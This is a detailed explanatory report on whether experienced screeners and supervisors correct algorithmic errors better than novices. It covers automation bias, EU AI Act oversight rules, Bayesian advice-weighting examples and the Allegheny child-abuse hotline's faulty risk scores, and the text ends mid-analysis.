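# Does professional experience help people correct for known errors in an algorithm's output? Evidence from screeners and supervisors

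## What counts as correcting an algorithm's error, and what counts as experience

Hospitals, courts and welfare agencies use algorithms that turn data about a case into a score, a label or an alert, which a member of staff then uses to help decide what to do. Some of the algorithms' mistakes come from poor predictions and others from ordinary software faults, and organisations often rely on staff to catch them. It seems natural that experienced staff would catch more of these mistakes than newcomers, and researchers have looked for this difference in groups including child abuse hotline workers, readers of medical images, baggage screeners and teachers.

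The answer matters more now that some laws require human review. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively, including many used in education, asylum and criminal justice. The high-risk rules will apply to most such uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce looser requirements of the same kind.

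There is much less agreement on who should do the reviewing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists who is qualified for oversight among the fundamental questions still to be answered. The European Commission's *Article 26* obliges organisations to choose people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", but does not mention years in the job. In practice, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the role goes either to subject experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or to people specially trained to detect AI failures. An organisation that assigns review to its longest-serving staff is assuming that seniority makes them able to judge accuracy and perhaps, to some extent, to detect AI failures.

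### Decision aids and overrides

A decision aid gives advice but leaves the decision to a person. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova write in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that many of these aids reduce the information about a case to a score or label for the likelihood of some outcome, such as complications from pneumonia or a child's removal from home. Others mark a suspicious patch on a scan or alert a doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact.

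An override is a decision against the tool's recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was right. For example, a doctor overrides the tool by dismissing either a false alarm or a true one.

When a tool produces only a score, it can be hard to say what counts as an override. The child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has a tool that rates each call from 1 to 20. When the part of the score that predicts removal from home reaches 18, staff need a supervisor's approval to leave the report uninvestigated, so the tool in effect recommends an investigation. For scores in the middle of the range, such as 11, the tool makes no particular recommendation, so researchers can't label any single decision an override and have to look at how the rate of investigation changes with the score.

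Automation bias means trusting a decision aid too much, by going along with its wrong output or its failure to flag a problem when available information contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, takes its definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who describe people using "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This can lead to commission errors, in which people act on a wrong alert, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the tool did not flag it.

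*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants made 58.8% fewer errors overall when the prescribing software gave correct advice, but 86.6% more when its advice was incorrect. They also missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software gave no warning than when they had no software. Automation bias also occurs with newer tools. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians working with an advanced language model showed this bias in their diagnoses.

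If no information available to a reviewer contradicts a wrong output, following it is bad luck, not automation bias. Automation bias also differs from complacency, which means checking too little. A review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency where several tasks compete for the operator's attention. A busy operator may check too little all day without making an error, because the tool happens to be right.

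Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people give an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. Some researchers use the term more narrowly, for people who lose faith in an algorithm after seeing it err, a pattern Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues documented in 2015. The wider sense is more useful for comparing veterans with novices, since a veteran may discount a tool from the first day, before seeing it make a mistake. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that overconfidence in their own ability can lead people to override accurate and fair outputs.

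Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection, where the overseer identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them, from synergy, a more demanding goal where the overseer must also leave good outputs alone. A reviewer who overrides everything will never show automation bias, but is useless because they also override the good outputs. Counting only the errors a reviewer catches therefore measures error detection but not synergy.

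### Known to whom?

A "known" error may be known to very different people, and findings about one situation do not automatically carry over to another.

Sometimes only the researcher knows that an output is wrong. Experimenters may plant it among right ones, or an organisation may discover a fault long afterwards and let analysts go back through the records. At the Allegheny hotline, a software fault put wrong risk scores on the staff's screens. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the staff did not know about the fault, although they could open the databases that held the correct information.

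In other settings, users have been told that the tool sometimes fails, but not when or how. The AI Act contains a similar warning, since it requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. The warning is more about overseers' own habits than about the tool, so a person could take it seriously and still not know which outputs to distrust.

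A user may also know how the tool fails, for instance that it sometimes reads a family's past referrals as zero or misses fractures near the edge of an image, and therefore know where to look for errors. The European Commission's text of Article 14 comes closer to describing this kind of knowledge when it requires overseers to be able to understand a system's "capacities and limitations", though it leaves open how specific a provider has to be.

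How experience could help depends on whether people have been told about the fault. Someone who hasn't been told must notice without prompting that the score does not fit the case, but someone with a precise description can check one field, which a newcomer might do as well as anyone. So if veterans show no advantage in correcting a fault that nobody told them about, we still don't know how they would do if it were described to them.

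### Task experience, tool experience, rank and certified skill

"Experienced" is at least as ambiguous as "known". Experience can be measured in time or number of cases, and it can refer to the task, with or without the tool, or to the particular tool. A radiologist with twenty years in the job whose hospital installed new software last month has a great deal of task experience but almost no tool experience. A colleague who qualified last year and trained on the software may have more tool experience.

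Rank is a position in the organisation. Supervisors usually have long task experience, but some now handle few cases themselves, and they often see a case only after a subordinate has framed it. Certified skill means someone has passed an examination or holds a licence. People can hold a certificate from their first day at work, and two people with the same certificate can have decades of difference in experience.

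Studies often merge different kinds of experience. At the hotline, Cheng and Chouldechova classed screeners as "senior" if they had handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and at least 300 after it. "Junior" screeners had started after the tool arrived and had also handled at least 300 reports. Everyone else went into a "temp" group. Despite their names, the groups are based on case counts, not rank. Comparing seniors with juniors mainly tests whether it matters to have done the job without the tool, but the comparison also reflects any differences between people who stay in a demanding job and people who leave it. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest splitting experience into years with the tool and years without it.

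PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, drawing on a 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues, reports that people rely less on technology as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions, but that familiarity with the technology can lead clinicians to accept wrong information from it. If both are true, a study that counts only total years in the job, without separating out familiarity with the technology, could find no difference because the two effects cancelled out.

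### Measuring correction

Correction means deciding differently when the tool's output is wrong than when the same output is right, in the direction that offsets the error. People do this by investigating more often when the tool has rated a case too low and less often when it has rated a case too high.

To measure this, researchers need to know which outputs were wrong, and that is often difficult outside experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that automation bias will be hard to prove in court, partly because for many decisions nobody can establish what the right outcome would have been. The hotline studies count an output as wrong when the score staff saw on the screen (the shown score) differs from the score the same model gives when its inputs are retrieved correctly (the assessed score). The assessed score is also a prediction and can be mistaken about the child.

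Suppose an agency's tool gives many cases the same low score. The score is right for half of them, but wrong for the other half, where the tool failed to read part of the file and the true risk is high. The two halves look identical on screen. Investigating any of these cases counts as an override, because a low score is a recommendation not to investigate. The table shows the share of cases that novices investigate, and the share that veterans investigate at three imaginary offices.

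| Group | Investigates when the low score is right | Investigates when the low score is wrong | Correction | Experience advantage over novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 30% | 20 points | |
| Veterans, office A | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 0 points |
| Veterans, office B | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 20 points |
| Veterans, office C | 5% | 35% | 30 points | 10 points |

Correction is the third column minus the second. The experience advantage is the veterans' correction minus the novices' correction. Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences:

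Experience advantage = (veterans' rate on wrong outputs − veterans' rate on right outputs) − (novices' rate on wrong outputs − novices' rate on right outputs)

Office A's veterans override the tool on 40% of cases and catch half of its errors, while the novices override it on 20% and catch under a third. A study that looked only at the wrong outputs would report a large benefit of experience. But these veterans investigate 20 points more often whether the tool is right or wrong, so they are no better than the novices at telling a wrong low score from a right one. Office C's veterans override the tool on 20% of cases, as the novices do, but they correct more errors because more of their overrides are on cases the tool got wrong.

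Office A's veterans may still be doing their jobs well, since an agency may want people who investigate readily when a missed case is a child in danger. How many needless investigations this causes depends on how common errors are. If only 50 of 1,000 low scores were wrong, the veterans would catch 25 of the errors and the novices 15, but the veterans would also open 285 needless investigations, compared with the novices' 95. An agency could get much the same result by telling its novices to investigate more often.

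A screener can correct for an algorithm's errors in this sense without noticing them. One who ignores the score and judges every call on its merits will investigate more of the high-risk cases, and so will correct for the tool's mistakes. The measure also depends on what the researcher holds constant. Comparing people's responses to right and wrong outputs that look the same shows whether they draw on other information. Many experiments instead show different people the same case with right advice, wrong advice or none, which shows how much the advice changes their decisions. Both designs are reasonable, but their percentages are not interchangeable.

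Real faults create another difficulty because they do not occur at random. Fogliato and colleagues found that the hotline's misestimated scores depended at least partly on the characteristics of the case. Cases with wrong scores may therefore have been more worrying in ways any listener would notice on the call, which would inflate everyone's apparent correction. Subtracting one group's correction from another's removes this inflation if it affects both groups equally, but not if supervisors send the most obviously alarming of those calls to veterans.

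Whether two groups correct equally also depends on the scale. Office A's veterans and the novices correct equally in percentage points, but the novices correct more in odds. When the score is wrong, the novices' odds of investigating rise about 3.9-fold and the veterans' rise about 2.3-fold. Cheng and Chouldechova used percentage points because most investigation rates at the hotline lay between 20% and 80%, where models in percentage points and in odds should fit about equally well. They then repeated their main analyses with logistic regression, which works in odds, and the findings held.

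An experience advantage is also harder to detect than correction itself, because its estimate combines the sampling error of four rates. If each of the four rates for office A and the novices came from 100 independent decisions, the 95% margin of error on the experience advantage would be about 17 percentage points. A small study that finds no difference between veterans and novices may therefore have had little chance of detecting one.

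## Why experience might help people correct errors, and why it might not

### Weighing one's own judgement against the tool's

A reviewer who studies a case and then sees a score has two estimates of the same thing. Statistics offers a standard rule for combining them when their errors are independent and neither runs systematically high or low. Each estimate gets a weight proportional to the inverse of its error variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, or roughly the typical size of its errors:

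Weight on the tool = (1 / tool's variance) ÷ (1 / tool's variance + 1 / own variance)

Suppose a tool rates risk on a 20-point scale with an error of 2 points (errors here are standard deviations). Without the tool, a novice judging the same cases has an error of 4 points and a veteran has an error of 2. The variances are 4 for the tool, 16 for the novice and 4 for the veteran, so the novice should give the tool 80% of the weight and the veteran 50%. Their errors would then be about 1.8 and 1.4 points, both smaller than the tool's.

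Now suppose that in 10% of cases the tool malfunctions and its error rises to 8 points, without any sign on the screen. If people knew which cases these were, the novice would cut the tool's weight to 20% and the veteran to 6%. They don't know, but they can see how far the score is from their own estimate. Because the variances of independent errors add, we can calculate the typical size of this gap both when the tool works and when it malfunctions. We can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of a malfunction from the gap in a particular case.

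| | Novice | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Typical gap when the tool works | √(16 + 4) = 4.5 points | √(4 + 4) = 2.8 points |
| Typical gap when it malfunctions | √(16 + 64) = 8.9 points | √(4 + 64) = 8.2 points |
| Likelihood of an 8-point gap when the tool works | 0.045 | 0.0065 |
| Likelihood of an 8-point gap when it malfunctions | 0.075 | 0.076 |
| Chance of malfunction, given an 8-point gap | 16% | 57% |
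| Weight the tool deserves at that gap | 71% | 25% |

The novice's 16% is 0.1 × 0.075 divided by the sum of 0.1 × 0.075 and 0.9 × 0.045, where each product is how often a state of the tool occurs times the likelihood for that state. The likelihoods assume bell-shaped errors and ignore the ends of the scale. If both people think a case deserves a 15 and the screen shows a 7, the novice should settle on about 9 and the veteran on about 13.

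Novices often disagree with a working tool by several points, mostly because of their own mistakes, so an 8-point gap gives them only weak evidence that the tool is wrong. Veterans seldom disagree with a working tool by that much, so the same gap is stronger evidence for them. This is the best argument for expecting experience to help, and it requires only that experience make people better at judging cases, even if they know nothing about software and have no special suspicion of machines.

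To spot the tool's errors, the person must also make mistakes that are independent of the tool's. If both rely on the same file, a missing page misleads both, and comparing their estimates won't reveal the error. Shared errors also make a weak judge's opinion less useful. If the novice's errors had a correlation of 0.5 with those of a working tool, the best weight on the tool would be 100%, because the novice's estimate would add nothing. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who combines private information with an AI's recommendation imperfectly, for example by neglecting this correlation.

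Professional radiologists seem to have the same trouble. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although information about the patient's context did. The paper's 2023 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), attributes the lost gains to radiologists giving the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and ignoring the overlap between the two.

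### When confidence grows and accuracy does not

The weighting rule uses a person's true error, but people can only act on the error they believe they have. A second veteran, for example, might have gained confidence on the job but no skill. This veteran's error is still 4 points, like the novice's, but the veteran believes it is 2. At an 8-point gap, this veteran puts the chance of malfunction at 57% when it is really 16%.

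The next table covers 1,000 cases. The tool works properly on 900 of them and malfunctions on 100. Each person suspects the tool when they think a malfunction is more likely than not.

| | Gap that arouses suspicion | Malfunctions suspected, of 100 | Sound scores suspected, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 12.4 points | 17 | 5 |
| Accurate veteran | 7.7 points | 35 | 6 |
| Overconfident veteran | 7.7 points | 39 | 77 |

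Even the accurate veteran misses most malfunctions, though many of the ones missed do little harm because a malfunctioning tool sometimes gives nearly the right score by chance. The overconfident veteran catches slightly more malfunctions but also suspects far more sound scores, much as office A's veterans did.

Subtracting the rate of suspicion on sound scores doesn't fully account for this. Measured that way, correction is 16 percentage points for the novice, 34 for the accurate veteran and 30 for the overconfident one. So the overconfident veteran appears to have an experience advantage of 14 points, but a novice could match it exactly by becoming suspicious at 7.7 points instead of 12.4. A reader can identify the overconfident veteran by the 77 needless suspicions. A study that finds an experience advantage should therefore also report how often each group overrides the tool when it is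 right.

*A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) pooled 36 studies in which 1,485 clinicians rated their confidence in judgements about mental health or psychological issues. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.15. Miller and colleagues point out that this is higher than many scholars had assumed, but it means that differences in confidence account for only about 2% of the differences in accuracy. The correlation was weakest when clinicians made repeated judgements, as screening staff do.

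Overconfidence also seems to matter more than distrust of machines. In a study of fact-checking with AI, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) conclude that people respond too little to the AI's predictions mainly because they overestimate the precision of their own information, and less because they underestimate the AI. If that holds in other jobs, reassuring veterans about a tool's quality would do little to change how they use it.

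### Errors that anyone can see

Experience may also make no difference because the error is too easy to spot. If the software has recorded a family's six previous referrals as zero, a newcomer who opens the file can count them as well as a veteran can. In the worked example's terms, reading the file reduces the novice's error to the veteran's level for that case, so the two should be equally suspicious of the software's output.

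At the other extreme, some errors leave no trace a person could find, and experience cannot help with those either. Experience should therefore help most with errors of middling difficulty, where the signs are available but take practice to read. A family's history on a screen is probably near the easy end of that range, while a caller's hesitation when asked who else lives in the house may be nearer the middle.

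A finding of "no difference" between more and less experienced reviewers is hard to interpret, because it can mean that both groups correct nearly every error or that both correct none. An organisation could trust either group with the review in the first case but should trust neither in the second.

### Jobs that teach too little

The worked example assumed that a veteran judges cases twice as precisely as a novice. Whether a job produces that improvement depends on what it lets people learn. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition works well, such as firefighting commanders. They were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, which are things a person can observe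 that have a stable relationship to what happens next, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Researchers found that some could recognise infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although they could not at first explain how. Long-range political forecasting lacks valid cues, and the highly educated specialists studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

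Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he spread typhoid to the people he predicted would get it.

Screeners at a child abuse hotline get patchy feedback at best. Someone visits the family and may find a problem only if the screener sends the report for investigation, so a screener who decides against it may never learn whether that was a mistake. Screeners get even less feedback about the tool. To learn what a faulty score looks like, they would have to find out afterwards which scores were faulty. They can't do this if nobody has discovered the fault, so a screener could handle thousands of cases with the tool without one confirmed malfunction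 to learn from.

Kahneman and Klein also warn that professionals are often expert in one part of their work and unskilled in another, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for instance, may be good with hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, a screener could be excellent at assessing families but have little sense of how the software behaves. Experience could still help, since in the worked example assessing the family well is enough to make a bad score look odd. But veterans would be no better than novices at catching errors that can be spotted only from the tool's behavior.

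More experienced clinicians are, on average, only slightly more accurate than less experienced ones. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies that related the training or clinical experience of 4,607 clinicians to the accuracy of their judgements about mental health and psychological issues. The average effect was d = 0.12, which means that the more experienced group scored 0.12 standard deviations higher on accuracy. In a random pair of one more experienced and one less experienced clinician, the more experienced one would be more accurate about 53% of the time. An update, *Experience in Clinical Judgment* (2014), found a similar effect in research from 1997 to 2010, with d = 0.16 across 6,685 clinicians.

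With an effect that small, the veteran in the worked example would have an error of nearly 4 points and would notice barely more malfunctions than the novice. But that effect is an average, and some studies found much larger ones. One of the largest in the 2009 collection, d = 1.71, came from a study by Lambert and Wertheimer that compared people who had no clinical experience with people who had a great deal. Most studies compared people who had some experience with people who had more. If most learning happens early, such comparisons will miss it. The "junior" screeners at the Allegheny hotline had each handled at least 300 reports, so they may already have been past the period of fastest learning.

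*Clinical Judgment Accuracy*, a reply to Spengler and colleagues, called the finding a wake-up call for the profession. Tracey and colleagues later argued that psychotherapy as a profession shows no evidence of expertise, which drew several published objections. In their answer in *Psychotherapy Bulletin*, they maintained that time in practice was unrelated to better clinical decisions or outcomes, but added that they did not think this was inherent to the work.

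Evidence about physicians is no more encouraging. In a 2005 systematic review of clinical experience and quality of care, Choudhry and colleagues found only one study, or 2% of the total, in which performance rose with years in practice on every outcome measured. They concluded that physicians who had practised longer might be at risk of giving lower-quality care. Some of this could be because physicians' knowledge goes out of date, which matters less for spotting a mistaken score than for choosing the latest treatment.

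### Experts who discount all advice

Experienced people may judge cases well but lose that benefit because of how they treat advice. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 national security professionals, mostly US government employees or contractors, with 301 members of the public recruited online. Everyone guessed a man's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric vehicles in 2016, whether a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and whether the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. They then received advice and could revise their answers. Everyone received the same numbers as advice, but half were told the numbers came from an algorithm and half that they came from other people.

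Logg and colleagues measured the weight people gave to advice, which is how far they moved towards it as a share of the gap between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first says 40%, hears 20% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 50%. Members of the public gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 30% or so that is usual in such experiments, and the overall difference between the groups was d = 0.60.

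Giving the algorithm's advice little weight made the professionals less accurate. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice came from people, but the public did better when both groups had the same advice from an algorithm. The professionals' low weights therefore look like a mistake, although a low weight is not always one. The accurate veteran in the worked example, for instance, should give the tool a weight of only 25% at an 8-point gap.

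The professionals took little notice of advice in general, good or bad. The bad advice put the chance of cyber sanctions at 12%, and the sanctions came on 29 December 2016, two days before the deadline. On Brier scores, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, that advice scored 1.55, against 0.08 for the advice about Tesla. But events with a 12% chance happen about one time in eight, and participants had no file they could have checked to discover that the advice was wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experienced people can neglect useful advice, but much weaker evidence about whether they can recognise a malfunction.

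The professionals differed from the public in ways other than experience. All but three were men, and they were older on average. They were not full-time forecasters. When asked how often they made forecasts at work, on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), they averaged 3.7, compared with 2.3 for the public.

### Fixed weights

In the worked example, an accurate veteran should give the tool less weight the further its prediction is from their own: 48% when the two agree, 25% when they are 8 points apart and 6% at 12 points. People may not adjust in this way. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people are biased towards "naïve advice-weighting", in which they average their own prediction with the algorithm's using the same weights every time, whether or not they have valuable information that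 the algorithm lacks.

If the accurate veteran had to give the tool's score the same weight in every case, the best weight would be 29%. That is too low for the nine cases in ten where the tool works and too high for the one in ten where it doesn't. A screener who always uses the same weight will lower the estimate by the usual amount in response to a low score, even after learning on the phone that a violent former partner has moved back in.

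If people give the tool's score a fixed weight, veterans might correct its errors no better on average than novices, even where veterans are better judges. Suppose both groups give the tool a weight of 50%, and a malfunction lowers the score by 8 points. On average, both groups' final estimates will be 4 points too low. The veterans' estimates will be less scattered, but their average correction will be the same.

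Another of Logg and colleagues' experiments shows how little people adjust the weight they give advice to match its quality. Participants who heard an estimate from one randomly chosen person gave it a weight of 24%, when 50% would have served them best. Participants who heard an algorithm's estimate, which drew on the guesses of 314 people, gave it 34%, when they should have abandoned their own guess altogether. The weight rose by 10 percentage points when it should have risen by 50. But this experiment compares two kinds of adviser, while Balakrishnan and colleagues' hypothesis is about a single adviser across many cases. A person might generally give a tool the same weight from case to case and still give it much less when its output is absurd.

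### Complacency in skilled operators

All of this assumes that people form their own estimate before they consider the tool's. A busy veteran who has seen the tool get thousands of cases right may stop doing so. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey linked complacency to competing demands on attention. They found it in both experts and beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They reached a similar conclusion about automation bias. Their review does not show that experts are more complacent than beginners.

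However, long experience with a reliable tool could make veterans worse at correcting its errors. Suppose the accurate veteran has learned over the years that the tool fails in 1% of cases, not 10%. An 8-point gap would then imply an 11% chance of malfunction, instead of the 57% implied by a 10% failure rate. A novice who has just heard that the tool fails in 10% of cases would put the chance at 16% and so be more suspicious than the veteran. If a software update then introduces a new fault, the veteran's knowledge of the tool's record is out of date and does more harm than the novice's lack of knowledge.

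People may also put in less effort when the tool is better. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes business professor Ethan Mollick's description of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications for mathematical ability. By Mollick's account, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. The experiment varied the tool's quality, not the recruiters' experience, so it is relevant to experienced workers only if long use of a tool makes people trust it in the same way that high quality does.

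### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations predict different things about data that organisations and researchers can collect.

| Why veterans might show no advantage | What the data should then look like |
|---|---|
| Anyone who opens the file can see the error | Both groups correct most errors, and both get worse when the file is slow to open or time is short |
| The job gives too little feedback | Veterans judge cases no better than novices even without the tool; an advantage appears in teams that learn how their cases turned out |
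| Veterans discount all advice | Veterans override more of the tool's wrong outputs and also more of its right ones |
| People give advice a fixed weight | Decisions move towards the tool by the same share of the gap whether it is large or small, and private information makes no difference |
| Skilled operators grow complacent | Veterans open fewer files, and correct less when they are busy or after a long run of right outputs |

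Researchers can detect general discounting from records of decisions alone, if they know which outputs were wrong. To learn whether a job teaches people to judge cases, they also need decisions made without the tool. To detect complacency, they also need logs of who opened which file. To test for fixed weights, they also need to know what people thought of a case before they saw the score, which few workplaces record because staff usually see the score and the case together.

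Several of these effects can also occur at once. Allen and Choudhury, for example, develop the economists' idea that experience makes people both better at spotting bad advice and more averse to taking any advice. A veteran could also discount the tool in the first year and grow complacent by the fifth, and a study that averaged over both periods might find no effect.

### The case that expertise builds error detection

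Researchers who admire experts see noticing that something doesn't fit as a large part of expertise. Klein holds that the ability to recognise an unusual situation is one of the marks of a real expert, and he and Kahneman cite physicians who sense that a case fits no familiar category and look for the true diagnosis. *Slowing down when you should* (2007) builds a model of medical judgement on this idea. It argues that experts handle most work quickly and without much analysis, and that a critical part of their skill is knowing when to stop and think hard. A screener with that skill would move quickly through hundreds of ordinary scores and stop to examine the strange one.

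This view is also consistent with the finding that people judge their own accuracy poorly. Kahneman and Klein distinguish between noticing a broken pattern in the world, which experts can do well, and telling one's own good intuitions from bad ones, which even experts do badly. A wrong score beside an alarming file is such a pattern, so a veteran might catch it without knowing how reliable their judgement is in general.

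The neonatal nurses probably come closest to showing that experience can help people correct an algorithm's errors. They recognised that an infant was ill before tests detected it, much as a reviewer must notice a problem when a tool fails to raise an alert. Some of the cues they relied on had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a newcomer could not have learned them from a textbook. Researchers later turned the cues into a training programme for new nurses, which suggests that instruction can teach some of what otherwise takes years to learn.

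But nurses on an infant ward soon see whether they were right, and the sceptics never denied that people learn under such conditions. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify. Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues, in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, likewise find that clinical experience both helps and harms physicians' judgement. The benefits include quick and accurate pattern recognition.

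Experience can reduce ordinary errors too, at least at first. A study of emergency physicians, summarised by the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, found fewer errors among those who had practised for over a year and a half, but no link between errors and a physician's age. If learning to catch a tool's mistakes follows the same pattern, comparing staff in their first months with staff in their third year has a fair chance of showing an advantage for experience, but comparing staff in their third and twentieth years may well show none.

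## Wrong risk scores at a child abuse hotline: did staff correct for them?

Staff at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Until August 2016, they had no assessment tool. They could look up a family's history in the county's databases, but one report may involve several adults and children, and staff had no efficient way to go through all the records. The county then introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses these records into a single score. For the next two and a half years, a software fault made many of the scores wrong, so researchers could later compare how staff acted when the score was right and when it was wrong.

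### How the tool produces a score

The first version of the tool contained two statistical models. According to a 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, its developers used nearly 77,000 referrals, as the county calls reports to the hotline, and could draw on 800 items of administrative data. These included earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health.

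One model estimated how likely a child was to be living away from home after an investigation. The other estimated how likely someone was to report the same child again. The tool converted each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering about a twentieth of past records. Staff saw only the highest score across both models and all the children on the referral. If a referral involved one child, who scored 15 for a new report and 17 for placement outside the home, staff would see a 17.

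The tool returns a score only after screeners have taken the call, looked people up in the county's data system and entered what they have learned. They can recommend an investigation, a dismissal or a preliminary visit to decide whether an investigation is warranted. Cheng and Chouldechova report that the whole process takes 25 to 35 minutes on average. Before the tool's launch, staff had a three-hour training session on how the model worked and how well it predicted.

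Referrals with a placement score of 18 or more carried a "mandatory" screen-in flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss them. A referral could show a score of 20 without a flag if the 20 came from the model that predicted new reports.

### How the fault changed the scores

The tool calculated each score in real time, using queries that fetched the family's details from the databases. Some of these queries wrongly returned zero. For example, if a child's mother had been in jail twice but the query returned zero, the model would calculate the risk as if she had never been in jail. The predicted risk would be too low, and the screen might show a 12 instead of a 16. Staff couldn't see the mistake on the screen, because the tool displayed the score without the information behind it. To find it, they would have had to open the correct records in the data system.

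Shown and assessed scores could also differ because the county sometimes had new information by the time analysts recalculated the scores, for example about which adult was the alleged perpetrator. Fogliato and colleagues think this new information affected the scores less than the false zeros did, but it means that some of the "wrong" scores may have been reasonable at the time.

Fogliato and colleagues analysed 10,946 referrals from the tool's first 17 months. The shown score was too low in 53%, too high in 24% and exactly right in 22%. Most errors were small, and only 10% of cases were off by more than 5 points. But of the 2,849 referrals that should have had a flag according to the assessed scores, 1,958 (69%) appeared without one. Another 41 had a flag they should not have had.

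On 223 referrals, the score on screen was right but the flag was missing. For example, if a child's true scores were 18 in both models and the fault cut the placement score to 14, the screen would still show 18, but without the flag.

### What staff did at the same shown score

Fogliato and colleagues' first analysis, published in 2020 with Maria De-Arteaga as first author, covered 11,802 referrals and mainly compared simple percentages. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of the referrals whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. The extra investigations in this range also seemed worthwhile, because the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated referrals with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated referrals.

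These are large differences, but the comparison is rough. Scores of 11 and 15 count as the same, and the referrals may have involved quite different allegations. Cheng and Chouldechova dealt with both problems by fitting a regression to 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018. They compared referrals with the same shown score and adjusted for the month, the supervisor and the details of the referral, including the ages of those involved and the type of abuse alleged.

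Staff were 12 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral when its score was too low than when the same score was right (95% confidence interval about 10 to 14). When the score was too high, they were 4 points less likely to screen it in (about 2 to 5). Both differences count as correction because they offset the error. Overall, staff screened in 43% of referrals in the sample. Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that the amount of correction depended on experience.

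The difference for scores that were too low was 27 points when adjusted only for the shown score, 16 after adjustment for month and supervisor, and 12 after adjustment for the details of the referral. Adjusting for things the researchers could not observe, such as the caller's tone of voice, might have reduced it further. But some of the adjustments may remove real correction. A screener who disregards a low score because the allegation is serious is correcting for the error, but adjusting for the allegation removes the effect of that decision from the difference.

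Staff corrected much more for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may find low scores easier to recognise as wrong, or may worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family needlessly. The type of error could also have contributed, because a screener who finds a long history behind a low score has specific evidence against it, and there may be no such evidence when a score is too high.

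### Comparing referrals with the same assessed score

Fogliato and colleagues analyzed the data again in 2022, this time comparing referrals with the same assessed score. This comparison measures something different, and its results can have the opposite sign even when staff behave the same way.

At a hypothetical hotline, staff give some weight to the score and some to their own reading of the case. Each extra point on the shown score makes them 1 percentage point more likely to investigate, and each extra point on the assessed score, which reflects what is actually in the file, makes them 2 percentage points more likely. The table gives the share of referrals they would investigate, starting from a base of 10%.

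| | Screen shows 12 | Screen shows 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed score is 12 | 46% | 50% |
| Assessed score is 16 | 54% | 58% |

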